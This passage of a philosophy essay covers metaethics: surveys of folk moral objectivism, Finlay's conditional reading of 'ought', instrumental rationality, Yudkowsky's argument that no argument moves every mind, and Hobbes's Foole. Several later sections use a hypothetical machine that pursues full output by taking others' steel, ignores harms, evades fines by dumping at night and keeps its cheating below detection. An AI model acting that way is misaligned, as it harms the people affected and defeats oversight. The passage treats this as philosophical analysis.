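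Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, think the original result is misleading because they suspect participants doubted that such an exotic judge had understood the harmful act. When they changed the design, in one study by varying how well an alien could understand the harm, they found high rates of objectivism. Participants tended to say that only the party who thought the act wrong was correct, at least when participants saw the harm as unjust. This is the most damaging result for the conditional reading, because an alien who fully understands stabbing can still be right that it does not reduce the number of pentagons.

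Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought earlier studies had offered participants too few options, so they explained the main philosophical positions and let people choose among them. They surveyed 172 people from an online panel and an American college, and kept the 117 whose answers showed enough care and understanding. Participants denied that there are objective moral truths in 77 per cent of their answers to general questions about morality and in 89 per cent of their answers about particular moral statements. No participant consistently gave realist answers.

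Much of the difference from earlier studies comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Earlier researchers had counted an answer as realist whenever it said that only one of two people from the same culture was right. When Pölzler and Wright did the same, the realist share for particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. Their own method may also have pushed participants towards anti-realism. Most questions offered four anti-realist options and only two realist ones, and none of the statements concerned murder or rape. The participants had also just had a lesson in the philosophy of morality, so their answers may not show what people assume when they are not thinking about theory.

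Anti-realist answers don't necessarily support the conditional reading. The most popular options were that moral truth depends on what most people in a culture believe, or on what the individual believes. But on the conditional reading, a whole culture can be mistaken about what promotes its ends, as doctors once were about bloodletting. The survey didn't offer the conditional reading as an option. Few participants chose error theory, but this doesn't count against it, since error theorists don't expect ordinary speakers to share their view. The figures are more relevant to expressivism, because participants classed moral sentences as true or false in about three quarters of their answers, though an expressivist like Blackburn would expect people to talk that way.

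Bush and Moss (2020) doubt that participants in such studies understand the questions as researchers intend. People may also choose answers to make a good impression. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants gave different answers about whether morality is objective when they were trying to choose answers that would impress a particular person, though telling them that someone would evaluate them had no effect. A student who says that a tribesman could be right about stabbing may therefore be trying to seem tolerant more than to state a theory of moral truth.

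### Where the conditional reading fits

The conditional reading works best for arguments between people who have much in common. They treat a moral question as having an answer, look for facts that bear on it, and assume that somebody has made a mistake. As Khoo and Knobe point out, theories that make moral claims relative to a speaker's standards also predict that people will become less sure that somebody is mistaken as the speakers' values diverge. A realist or an error theorist can accept that finding, but needs an extra explanation for it, such as confusion about the question or a wish to be polite.

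Finlay's explanation works less well when speakers insist that an outsider who understands the harm has said something *false*. He can reply that they are judging the outsider's claim by their own ends, as with the cancelled train. This may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to test, because he can account both for people who call the outsider mistaken and for people who don't. There may be no single pattern in these judgments to explain. According to *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), even people who reject universal moral truths regard highly unusual moral positions as mistaken.

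The conditional reading has most trouble with doubts about one's own ends. A woman in a slaveholding society might notice that slavery causes the kind of suffering her neighbours say they want to prevent. The reading describes this discovery very well. But she may then ask whether the things she and her neighbours want most are the right things to want. Finlay would have to tell her, as he told Cepheus, that her question has no meaning until she supplies a further end. She probably has none in mind, and she may suspect that everyone she knows, herself included, has been wrong all along about what to want.

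## Whether means-end reasoning itself needs an unconditional rule

The woman in the slaveholding society doubts her ends. Other critics of the conditional reading accept a person's ends for the sake of argument and ask why having them should affect what he ought to do. One answer is that everyone ought to take the means to his ends, but that "ought" seems to hold whatever anyone wants. If so, hypothetical imperatives would depend on a categorical one.

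### Whether ends pass anything on to means

In *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010), Chappell compares two pieces of advice to a sadist. One is that if he wants to torture children, he should seek psychiatric help. The other is that if he wants to torture children, he should volunteer as a babysitter. Anyone who accepts the first and learns that the man has this desire must conclude that he should seek help. But someone can accept the second and still insist that he has no reason at all to become a babysitter. Only the second is a hypothetical imperative, although both mention a desire.

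Chappell concludes that "if you want X, you should do Y" means something like "supposing that X is a worthy goal, you should do Y". Means inherit their worth from ends, so they inherit none from a worthless end. He calls a theory that allows only hypothetical imperatives a form of nihilism, and compares it to an irrigation system with no water. A follower of Hume could avoid this by saying that we really are required to act on our desires, but this would absurdly imply that a sadist who controls himself is making a mistake.

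One reader suggested in the comments that a desire might give a person only some reason to act, which other reasons can outweigh. Chappell answered that this gives up the main attraction of Hume's approach, the hope of doing without mysterious demands on people. If Hume's followers say that every desire really gives a reason, they accept a demand of the same kind and disagree with their opponents only about which acts it favours.

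Chappell's view fits the common intuition that nobody is required to take the means to something he merely happens to desire. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, shares this intuition and says that it encourages a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about means and ends. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, points out that if we have reason to take the means only when we should have the end, we can't explain what is rational about pursuing a bad end cleverly. A poisoner who knowingly puts sugar in the glass, while still hoping to kill, fails at something a competent poisoner gets right.

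The objection is less damaging to the conditional reading than the word "nihilism" suggests. Facts about what promotes an end remain facts even if no end is worth anything, and Finlay already grants that nothing has authority over every agent. The objection does more damage to Foot's 1972 view. If Chappell is right, the people of Leningrad had no reason to ration their bread unless the city was worth saving, however much they loved it. Foot could have said that loving it was enough, but then a poisoner who was just as devoted to his project would also have a reason to pursue it.

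### The poisoner's conclusion

Kant thought that a poisoner's instructions were as good, as rules of skill, as a physician's. But they seem to lead to an unwelcome conclusion:

- If the poisoner wants to kill his rival, he ought to use arsenic.
- He wants to kill his rival.
- So he ought to use arsenic.

The argument has the same form as "If it's Sunday, the shop is shut; it's Sunday; so the shop is shut." Its premises may both seem true, yet hardly anyone accepts its conclusion. Philosophers call the last step "detaching" the ought, and they have proposed several ways to block it.

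John Broome and others think that the "ought" covers the whole conditional and not just its second half. Write E for "he intends the end", M for "he takes the means" and O for "he ought to see to it that". The two readings are then:

- Narrow scope: if E, then O(M).
- Wide scope: O(if E, then M).

On the wide-scope reading, the poisoner ought to avoid intending to kill while not taking the means. He can do this either by using the arsenic or by giving up the intention to kill, so it doesn't follow that he ought to use the arsenic.

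The symmetry objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls it, is that the rule treats every way of complying alike. A student who intends to pass an exam, believes she must study for it, and does not study could restore coherence by talking herself out of the belief, but that seems worse than studying. The Supplement also considers a man who intends to stay in power and believes he must kill his rival to do so. If he has a reason to be coherent, and reasons for an end carry over to the means, he seems to have a reason to intend the murder.

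Mark Schroeder prefers narrow scope. *The scope of instrumental reason* (2004) begins with Ronnie, who is keen on dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. The news that there will be dancing at tonight's party has different implications for what each of them ought to do. Narrow scope captures this difference directly, because an "ought" about the means applies only to someone who has the end, whereas the wide-scope rule applies equally to both men. Schroeder accepts that murderers have a reason to take the means to their end, but says that other reasons greatly outweigh it. We find it odd to mention such a reason because mentioning it suggests that it matters. This is close to what Chappell's reader proposed, and Chappell's answer applies to it too.

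Schroeder (2005) argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that Kant also held a narrow-scope view. Kant wrote that only the moral imperative needs a special explanation, because hypothetical imperatives presuppose that the person has the end. The wide-scope rule presupposes no end and applies to everyone, so it looks like a categorical imperative itself, and Kant's contrast would be lost. On Schroeder's reading, Kant could still block the poisoner's conclusion. A person can choose a wicked end but cannot will it in the full sense, because it fails the test of the categorical imperative. The rule about means therefore never applies to the poisoner. This solves the problem for Kant, but not for anyone who wants hypothetical imperatives without a moral law behind them.

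On Finlay's theory, the first premise means that, given the rival's death, arsenic is the likeliest of the poisoner's options. He denies that it is an ordinary conditional. In *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, Finlay (2010) uses this reading to explain why the conclusion does not follow. He thinks "ought" claims, like probabilities, hold only relative to what we take as given. With probabilities, if a die has landed on an even number, the chance that it shows a two is one in three. If we also know that the number is greater than three, the chance of a two is zero, although the first statement is still true.

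*Why 'Ought' Detaches* defends the opposite view, that such conclusions can follow within limits, because context determines how to understand the word "ought". The two views may differ less in practice than the papers' titles suggest. In Finlay's example, someone watching a crime documentary can say "The murderer should have used a gun!" without recommending murder, because everyone knows whose ends are in question.

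Of these solutions, Finlay's fits the conditional reading best, and Muehlhauser could also use it when he translates "ought" into a prediction about desires. But Finlay's solution applies to the physician as much as to the poisoner. Even when the end is benevolent, a means-end claim doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything without qualification.

### The rule behind the advice

Jean Hampton, an American philosopher who wrote *The Authority of Reason* (1998), welcomed the result that Schroeder thinks Kant could not accept. She argued that hypothetical imperatives get their force from a categorical one and have the same "mysterious objectivity" as the moral law, because having a desire is different from being under an obligation to serve it. On her view, a philosopher who finds unconditional moral demands incredible should also find an unconditional demand to take the means to our ends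 incredible.

Korsgaard makes a similar argument by distinguishing particular hypothetical imperatives from the general rule behind them. "If you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" depends on a particular end, while "Take the means to your ends" applies to every rational being, whatever their ends. Korsgaard reports that the Kant scholar Thomas Hill disagrees, counting the general rule as hypothetical because we can't tell what it requires of someone until we know their ends. But Hill's reason concerns what the rule requires and leaves open why people should follow it.

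Korsgaard also denies that the rule gets its force from desire. A person who wants to be healthy but hasn't decided to pursue health is not yet required to exercise. Someone with a duty to stay healthy would have a reason to exercise even if she didn't want to be healthy. The requirement comes from willing the end, which means setting oneself to cause it. Since means are just the causes available to an agent, taking them is part of willing the end. She thinks that the moral law also comes from the nature of willing, so either both principles hold or neither does. She adds that both the end and the means must be morally permissible, so on her view the poisoner has no reason to use the arsenic.

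A follower of Hume might try to keep everything hypothetical by saying that people ought to take the means to their ends because they have a further desire to get what they want. James Dreier argued in a 1997 paper that this cannot work, using a story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

In Carroll's story, Achilles tries to get a Tortoise to accept a simple proof from Euclid. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't yet see why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. That requires yet another premise, and months later they are still adding premises. The usual moral is that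 a rule of inference can't be just another premise, because drawing a conclusion from premises requires using a rule.

Dreier saw the same problem in reasoning about action. Suppose that Foot's traveller wants to go home and knows that the six o'clock train is the only way to get there, but feels no inclination to board it. We tell him to take the means to his ends, and he answers that he doesn't care about that. If we somehow gave him a desire to do it, he would have a second end, which boarding the train would also serve. But his trouble was that he doesn't go from having an end to taking the means, and a second or third desire wouldn't make him any more likely to do so.

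Dreier concluded that the means-end rule has a special status, because without it no desire could give anyone a reason to do anything. He was sympathetic to Hume, and he did not think moral rules share this status.

### Finlay's denial that there is any such rule

Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, accepts that an unconditional rule of means-end reasoning would be a serious problem for Hume's followers, but argues that there isn't one. He sets two conditions for a genuine command of reason. It must be evidently reasonable to expect people to follow it, and they must be able to break it.

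Finlay starts with the simple rule that people ought to take the means to what they desire, and revises it until it is reasonable. A man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring may find that he can get one only by stealing it, so the rule has to let him give up the end. The rule also can't apply to everything a person desires or values. Someone who values world peace, but believes it could be achieved only by slaughtering half the world's population, doesn't have to stop valuing peace. Finlay ends up with a rule about intentions. If you intend an end and believe some action is necessary for it, you ought either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

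Finlay then argues that nobody can break this rule. To intend an end is to intend to act to bring it about, which includes doing whatever one believes is necessary. He considers the objection that people do not intend everything they know they are doing. A man who turns on the light to avoid stepping on the kitten may know that this will startle the fish without intending to startle them. Finlay replies that startling the fish does not help the man see the kitten, but he thinks turning on the light will. As long as he is trying to see the kitten, he must therefore be aiming to turn on the light.

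A common example of irrationality is a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine that the smoker still intends never to smoke again as he lights it. He may have abandoned that goal, or changed it to stopping after this cigarette. He may even tell himself that his deadline for quitting hasn't passed yet. He probably still *wishes* to stop, but the rule doesn't cover wishes.

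This gives Finlay an answer to Dreier. If the traveller knows that the train is the only way home and stays on the bench, he no longer intends to go home. People don't need a rule telling them to intend the means they know are necessary, because nobody intends an end without also intending those means. According to Finlay, the desire that directs us to take the means is whichever desire directs us to seek the end. Advice is still useful because people often don't know the means, or need prodding to make up their minds.

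Finlay's argument covers only necessary means, as he admits in a footnote. Suppose two trains go to the traveller's town, and the traveller knowingly takes the slow one, though he is in a hurry and has nothing to gain by it. He has not abandoned his end, but he seems to have gone wrong. Finlay thinks he could extend his argument to such cases, but does not do so there.

Korsgaard would also object that willing an end is more than a state of mind at one moment. In her view, someone who let every difficulty or temptation put him off would never really will anything, and would hardly exist as an agent. Finlay answers that this makes the rule of taking the means to one's ends like advice to brush one's teeth, which one can ignore now and then without harm. He also asks why a person should mind failing to exist in this sense, since Buddhists and existentialists regard the self as a fiction.

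Finlay may be right about many smokers, but his claim is hard to test. A man who lies in bed watching the clock, still meaning to catch his train, looks like a counterexample. Finlay has to say that the man only wishes to catch it. If Finlay would say this about anyone who fails to act, he has decided how to use the word "intend", and we can still criticise the man in bed even if we don't call his fault a failure to act on an intention.

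### Millgram's practical nihilism

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Nihilism* (2023) raises a different objection to Korsgaard. According to Millgram, Korsgaard argued in an earlier paper that instrumentalism, the view that reason requires only taking the means to our ends, is an unstable position between nihilism and accepting categorical reasons. On this account, any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism can be turned into an argument for accepting categorical reasons, and any argument for stopping at instrumentalism can be turned against instrumentalism itself. Korsgaard thought we have to accept categorical reasons because nihilism is not an option in practice. Millgram thinks it is an option, and therefore considers her argument incomplete.

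Millgram's nihilism differs from Mackie's error theory. He argues that people are so bad at working out what to do that they don't know what doing it well would look like. Part of his evidence comes from childbirth. In nineteenth-century England, 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of births outside the maternity hospitals killed the mother. Allowing for the larger families of earlier periods, Millgram puts a woman's lifetime risk at 3 to 5 per cent. Most women knew someone who had died this way, and nobody wanted to die or to kill his wife, but people did not draw the obvious conclusion that they should avoid sex.

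Doctors also used useless or harmful treatments for centuries. Millgram suggests that they cared a great deal about curing patients but not enough about effectiveness to check whether their methods worked. He finds the same failing in recent medicine. Surgeons used to inject cement into fractured spines. When two careful trials found this no better than a placebo, some surgeons answered that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient. Millgram tells readers who list the things they do effectively that the old doctors could have made a similar list. He makes an exception for simple acts such as lifting a cup, which evolution has had millions of years to perfect.

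The evidence about sex is weak, because people who accept a risk for pleasure or children may be choosing sensible means to what they want most. The medical evidence is much better, but it shows that people often reason badly about means, not that they can't reason better. Controlled trials are a better method, and we can call the old doctors failures only because we have a fair idea of what success would have been. Millgram acknowledges in a note that parts of his argument rely on our grasp of means-end reasoning. His practical advice, that we should try to benefit from failure instead of trying to reason better, also recommends a means to an end.

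### One unconditional rule and morality

A defender of the conditional reading can accept most of this without changing her view of what moral sentences mean. Whether thefts make people less secure is a factual question that does not depend on any rule of reason. She has to concede something only if she adds that a man who wants people to be secure therefore has a *reason* not to steal. That claim relies on a link between ends and means that is not itself one of his ends, and, as Dreier shows, she cannot supply it by giving him another desire. She can treat the link as a rule of reason, as Korsgaard does, or as part of what it is to intend something, as Finlay does.

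If someone who thinks every "ought" is hypothetical treats the requirement to take the means to one's ends as an unconditional rule of reason, she has to give up that view. She also can no longer use Mackie's argument that unconditional demands are too strange to exist. Korsgaard and Hampton think this leaves her with no principled ground for rejecting unconditional moral demands.

Dreier's argument gives a reason to treat the means-end rule differently from moral rules. The traveller who never takes the means to any end can't act on any reason, while a burglar who cares nothing for householders can still act on many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that giving means-end reasoning this special status appears to threaten the rational authority of morality. To put moral rules on the same footing, a Kantian has to show separately that nobody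 can act without them. Korsgaard's argument from valuing our own humanity is meant to show this.

Korsgaard makes a bolder claim in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that the means-end rule could not bind anyone unless there were also norms for which ends to adopt. Her claim is understandable, because if a person's end is simply whatever he is pursuing now, we can describe anyone who neglects the means as having changed his mind, and he never breaks the rule. So his end must still bind him when his inclinations change. But his own decision seems enough to make it binding. A man who resolved last month to learn Greek and has not opened the grammar since is failing to do what he resolved, though nothing required him to learn Greek. And even if some ends are required, they might include his own future health without including anybody else's.

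The means-end rule itself gives no grounds for objecting to the factory machine. If the machine aims at full output and believes that it needs the steel next door, it can comply equally well by taking the steel or by giving up full output. The rule forbids only continuing to aim at full output without taking the steel.

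## Whether any argument could move every possible mind

Each of the rationalists had to assume something about agents that may not be true of the factory machine, but perhaps someone will find a better argument. Yudkowsky (2008) maintains in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument, about morality or anything else, would persuade every possible mind. He was writing against people who expected any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the right morality by itself.

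### The little grey man

Yudkowsky begins by counting the minds that a designer could specify completely in a trillion bits, each a 0 or a 1. There are about two to the power of a trillion of them. The claim that all of these minds accept a certain argument has that many chances to be false, since a single exception would refute it, and the claim that at least one of them rejects the argument has just as many chances to be true.

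The enormous number of possible minds doesn't settle whether an argument could move all of them. There are infinitely many triangles, and they all have three sides. If accepting certain arguments were part of being a mind in the same way, every possible mind would accept them, however many there could be. Yudkowsky says only that the number "would seem to argue" for his conclusion.

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system, so something physical happens in it when it accepts an argument. He supposes that a certain transistor outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind assents. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in physics forbids this. For the argument to persuade the second mind too, a little blue woman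 would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments" and not of the arguments.

He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that can review the mind's code and overrule it. But whatever does the reviewing is also part of the mind that somebody built. If we removed every assumption from a mind to reach an impartial judge underneath, we would be left with something like a rock, which no argument could persuade.

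Yudkowsky's grey man example shows only that someone could build a system to reject any given argument, which few moral philosophers would deny. A voltage counts as assent only because of how it connects to everything else the mind does. If the mind still believes the premises and acts as though the conclusion were true, but reports "no" at one moment, it is more like a man with a tic than a man who disagrees. To build a real dissenter, the engineer would have to change much more, and at some point a Kantian could say that the result no longer reasons. Kant had in mind only rational beings, a much smaller class than the systems an engineer could build.

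### Arithmetic and barrels

An engineer could build a calculator that shows 5 whenever someone adds 2 and 2, and no proof would change the display. Argument doesn't move Carroll's Tortoise either, since he accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. People don't conclude from such cases that arithmetic is a matter of opinion.

Yudkowsky has a similar example about evidence. A reasoner can use Bayes's rule to revise probabilities when new evidence comes in, but has to start with some probabilities, called a prior. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, which suits a person who begins with no idea of the proportions, puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind can also follow Bayes's rule correctly and arrive at 2/7, for instance if it started out certain that the barrel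 held six red balls and six white ones, so that two red and five white are left. Neither mind has miscalculated, and seeing the same five balls does not force them to agree, even though there is a fact about what is in the barrel.

People who reject moral realism because no argument could persuade every mind are therefore holding morality to a standard that arithmetic and science also fail to meet. Yudkowsky does not make this mistake. He concludes that validity and objectivity, whatever they are, can't depend on an argument that would convince every physically possible mind.

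This removes one objection to realism, but it doesn't show that moral arguments work like arguments about what is in a barrel. If the mind that was certain of six red balls sees a seventh, it must change its view to make sense of what it sees. Until then it will probably lose bets, which hinders almost any goal the winnings could have served. But the machine that takes the steel, like Williams's cruel husband, may never meet anything that forces it to change its view in this way.

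A more useful question is whether some moral argument would move every mind that reasons *well*. We need to define reasoning well without mentioning morality, or we could make the answer "yes" by calling every dissenter unreasonable. One fair test is whether a mind forms accurate beliefs about a wide range of subjects and chooses effective means to its ends. A mind that rejected arithmetic would fail this test, but the machine could pass it. If there are moral facts, the machine might discover them and agree that stealing is wrong. It would then be an amoralist, and its accurate beliefs would still not determine what it did.

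### Why better reasoning may change nothing

Economists and philosophers often describe a rational choice as one that maximises expected utility. An agent calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

Suppose the factory can save 10 by dumping its waste in the river, and that dumping has a probability p of causing a harm of 100 to people downstream. Let w be the weight the agent gives to that harm, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Not dumping is worth 0, and dumping is worth:

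10 − (100 × w × p)

An agent who gives full weight to the harm will dump while the risk, p, is below 0.1 and stop once it exceeds 0.1. If he believes the risk is 2 per cent, he values dumping at 8. If a scientist then shows him that the risk is 20 per cent, that value falls to −10 and he stops. He already cared about the people downstream, so the scientist has not given him a new end.

An agent that gives the harm no weight gains 10 from dumping, whatever p is. The scientist can convince this agent of the risk too. It may check her figures, find a mistake and raise the estimate to 25 per cent, but it then multiplies the harm by zero and goes on dumping. If w is 0.05, even a certain harm subtracts only 5 from the 10, so the agent still dumps. No discovery about p can stop an agent whose w is below 0.1.

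A fine can stop the agent that gives the harm no weight. A 30 per cent chance of a fine of 50 has an expected cost of 15, which makes dumping worth −5. But the fine deters the agent only while the chance of receiving it is above 20 per cent. If the agent finds a way to reduce the chance to 10 per cent, perhaps by dumping at night, dumping is worth 5 again. Greater intelligence would help it find such a way but would not by itself raise w.

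The calculation does not determine what w should be. Moral rationalists can reply that there is more to reason than maximising expected utility, and that an agent with w at zero has made a mistake. But they still have to explain how the agent could discover the mistake. Checking its predictions will not reveal it, since they may all be correct. If someone offers to raise its w, the agent will presumably judge the offer by its present values, and see that accepting would lead it to give up savings for something it does not value now. This lends some plausibility to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

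### What argument can still do

Hardly anyone has a single, exact weight for each thing they care about. People have many ends, some of them vague, and they seldom compare them all. So there are more ways to persuade them by argument than the example of the two agents at the river suggests.

The scientist's method was to correct a belief about the facts, which can work on any agent if the facts are relevant to one of its goals. If the steel next door is the wrong grade and would crack the machine's rollers, telling the machine so is enough to protect the steel. But if the machine wrongly believed that the grade was unsuitable, correcting that belief would lead it to take the steel.

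An argument can also reveal a conflict between a person's ends. A factory owner might dump waste every week and take his daughter fishing downstream on Sundays without ever connecting the two. Once someone points this out, he can't comfortably keep doing both, but the argument doesn't determine whether he stops dumping or takes his daughter to another river. The machine has only one goal, so it has no such conflict to reveal.

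People sometimes come to treat as an end something they first wanted only as a means. A man may start saving because he is afraid of poverty, and thirty years later be rich, alone and still unwilling to heat his house. Hume's chain of questions about exercise and health could help him. If he asks what the money is for, he may find that hoarding it no longer serves anything he cares about. Again, such questions need not make a person morally better, since someone who asks why he is honest may find that he only ever wanted a good name. The machine's makers presumably wanted full output as a means to profit, but this gives the machine no reason to reconsider, because output is its final goal.

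A fourth kind of argument appeals to doubt about one's own values. Suppose an agent thinks that dumping has a 50 per cent chance of causing the harm, but isn't sure whether harm to strangers matters. If it gives a probability of c to the view that the harm matters in full, and the remaining probability to the view that it doesn't matter at all, dumping is worth 10 − 50c, so the agent should stop once c is above 0.2. It's therefore enough to persuade the agent that there is a one in four chance that strangers matter.

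This is probably the best hope for the woman in the slaveholding society, who suspects that everyone she knows has been wrong about what to want. But it works only on an agent who wants to value the right things, whatever they are. The machine could think it 90 per cent likely that moral realists are right about stealing and still ignore that when deciding what to do, much as an atheist can be sure what a religion forbids without feeling any need to obey.

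One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed building such openness into a machine by giving it a great deal of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the machine would use to make that judgment and where that code would come from. The reader answered that if people already knew what the code was, the machine would not be smarter than a human. The reader has a point that designers don't need to know the answer in advance, just as telescope builders don't need to know what they will see. But Yudkowsky also has a point, because designers do have to give the machine some way of telling better answers from worse ones, and another possible mind could lack it.

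A speaker can usually assume much more about human hearers. In the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry*, Hume points out that a man who calls someone his enemy or rival is speaking about his own situation and doesn't expect everyone to share his feelings. If he calls the person vicious or depraved, he expects his whole audience to agree. He therefore has to take a point of view he shares with them and appeal to a concern for humanity that everyone feels to some degree. Hume thought this concern could be too weak to move a finger and still make people prefer, other things being equal, what is useful to mankind. He described it as "some particle of the dove" mixed into us along with the wolf and the serpent. Yudkowsky also allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human, though he thinks this would mean much less to a philosopher than persuading every mind.

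This is an early version of the idea behind the conditional reading. It also explains why moral arguments so often seem as if they should move any mind, since nearly everyone we have argued with was human.

### The Foole

If a hearer does not care about others, a speaker can still appeal to self-interest. Many philosophers have tried to show that a completely selfish person has good reason to keep his promises and respect other people's property. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours have agreed to help each other, and each can keep or break the agreement. The first number in each cell is what you get, and the second is what your neighbour gets.

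| | Neighbour keeps | Neighbour breaks |
|---|---|---|
| You keep | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You break | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your neighbour keeps the agreement, you get 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If your neighbour breaks it, you get 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking it is better for you either way. Your neighbour can reason the same way, so you each end up with 1 when you could each have had 3.

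Taking turns does not help. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they brought in both harvests together, but the one whose corn ripens later would have to help first and trust the other to return the favour after getting his own harvest in. Because neither trusts the other, both lose their harvests.

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considers a man in the second farmer's position. Scholars still call him the Foole, using Hobbes's spelling. The Foole agrees that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, given that reason requires each man to seek his own good. He is most interested in cases where the gain is large enough to let him ignore the power of other men, as when someone seizes a kingdom.

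Hobbes answers that a lucky accident does not make an action reasonable if the action was likely to destroy the man who took it. He then argues that nobody can survive a war of all against all by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members misjudge him, and he can't sensibly stake his life on their doing so.

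The answer is, in effect, that the Foole considers one agreement when he should consider many. Vanderschraaf (2009) works this out with game theory in *The Invisible Foole*. Suppose people keep agreements only with those who have never cheated. On the figures above, a man who always keeps his agreements gets 3 from each. A man who cheats the first time gets 5, and then only 1 each time because nobody trusts him. Over three agreements, the first man gets 9 and the second gets 7, and the gap widens with every further agreement. So even a selfish man should keep his agreements if he expects to make more than two.

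Vanderschraaf thinks this argument refutes the Foole only in some circumstances. It fails in a community that is about to break up, because there will be too few later agreements to make up for the lost 5. It also depends on how the neighbours behave. If they all cheat, a man who alone keeps faith gets 0 instead of 1. If they keep faith with everybody, including known cheats, he does best by cheating every time. Hobbes assumes that people reward good faith and punish bad faith, but doesn't argue that they will.

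Vanderschraaf takes a stranger difficulty from Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms. Suppose everyone knows that nobody lives long enough to make a million agreements, everyone knows that everyone else knows this, and so on. If two people reached the last possible agreement, they would have no future agreements to protect, and both would cheat. Since they would cheat in the last one, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agreement, back to the first. Real people probably escape this because they don't share so much certainty about each other, so Hobbes's answer may work better for people who are somewhat unsure of one another than for perfect reasoners.

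### The knave and the invisible cheat

The Foole is rash, since he asks about seizing kingdoms and says openly that he thinks cheating is reasonable. Hume's "sensible knave" is more careful. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and nearly always follows it. He cheats only when he can gain a good deal without being noticed or doing real damage to the system of trust he benefits from. He is an awkward exception for Hume, who had said that no theory of morals could be useful unless it showed that duty is in each person's true interest.

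Hume admits that it will be hard to satisfy a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. He says that honest people feel revulsion at treachery, and that someone who doesn't feel it has lost an important motive for virtue. He adds that honest people enjoy a peace of mind worth more than the knave's winnings, and that knaves often give in to one temptation too many and ruin themselves. These remarks are sensible about human beings, but a machine would have no peace of mind to lose and might have no trouble limiting its cheating.

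With the figures from the prisoner's dilemma, the value of cheating depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose that after each agreement there is a nine in ten chance of another, so a person can expect ten in all. Always keeping the agreement is then worth 30 on average. Cheating every time is worth 14 if the neighbours notice at once, and 50 if they never notice. The two policies are worth the same when each act of cheating has a one in nine chance of coming to light, and cheating is worth more when the chance is lower.

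Vanderschraaf considers the extreme case of this by giving the Foole the ring from Plato's *Republic*, which a shepherd uses to become invisible, kill the king of Lydia and take his throne. In Vanderschraaf's version, the ring also lets the wearer look like someone else. This "Invisible Foole" can make an agreement in disguise, collect what he is owed, and vanish when it is his turn to do his part. No such ring exists, but a masked robber or someone with a stolen credit card number comes quite close to having one.

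Vanderschraaf offers two answers on Hobbes's behalf. The Invisible Foole's power might not last, in which case he has to consider his reputation. And if too many agreements failed for no visible reason, people might stop keeping agreements with anyone, which would hurt him too. The second answer is ingenious, but it gives him a reason only to cheat rarely enough to preserve people's trust, which is what the sensible knave already does.

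### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought Hobbes should have given the Foole a different kind of answer. According to Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier objects that Hobbes and the Foole both ask what each action will bring them, and differ only in how far ahead they look. A man who keeps his promises for the sake of later benefits "exhibits no real constraint", in Gauthier's words, and will break them whenever the benefits run out. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, suggests that Hobbes was closer to the better answer than Gauthier's objection implies, and reads his reply as an unfinished argument that it is prudent to bind oneself.

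In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) distinguishes between two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with others of his own kind even when he could gain by breaking them, but does not let straightforward maximisers exploit him. If everyone could tell which kind the others were, constrained maximisers would get a payoff of 3 with each other and 1 with the rest, while straightforward maximisers would get 1 with everybody. So a selfish person who could choose which kind to be would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

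Nobody can read other people that clearly. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can often guess their intentions but sometimes get them wrong. Suppose half the population is constrained, and that constrained maximisers always recognise each other but mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of themselves with probability t. Constrained maximisers then average a payoff of 2 − 0.5t, and straightforward maximisers average 1 + 2t. Constrained maximisers do better as long as t is below 0.4, which is a fairly generous allowance for error. At 0.4, both kinds average 1.8. But an unusually good deceiver who could fool constrained maximisers six times in ten would average 2.2 by pretending to be one.

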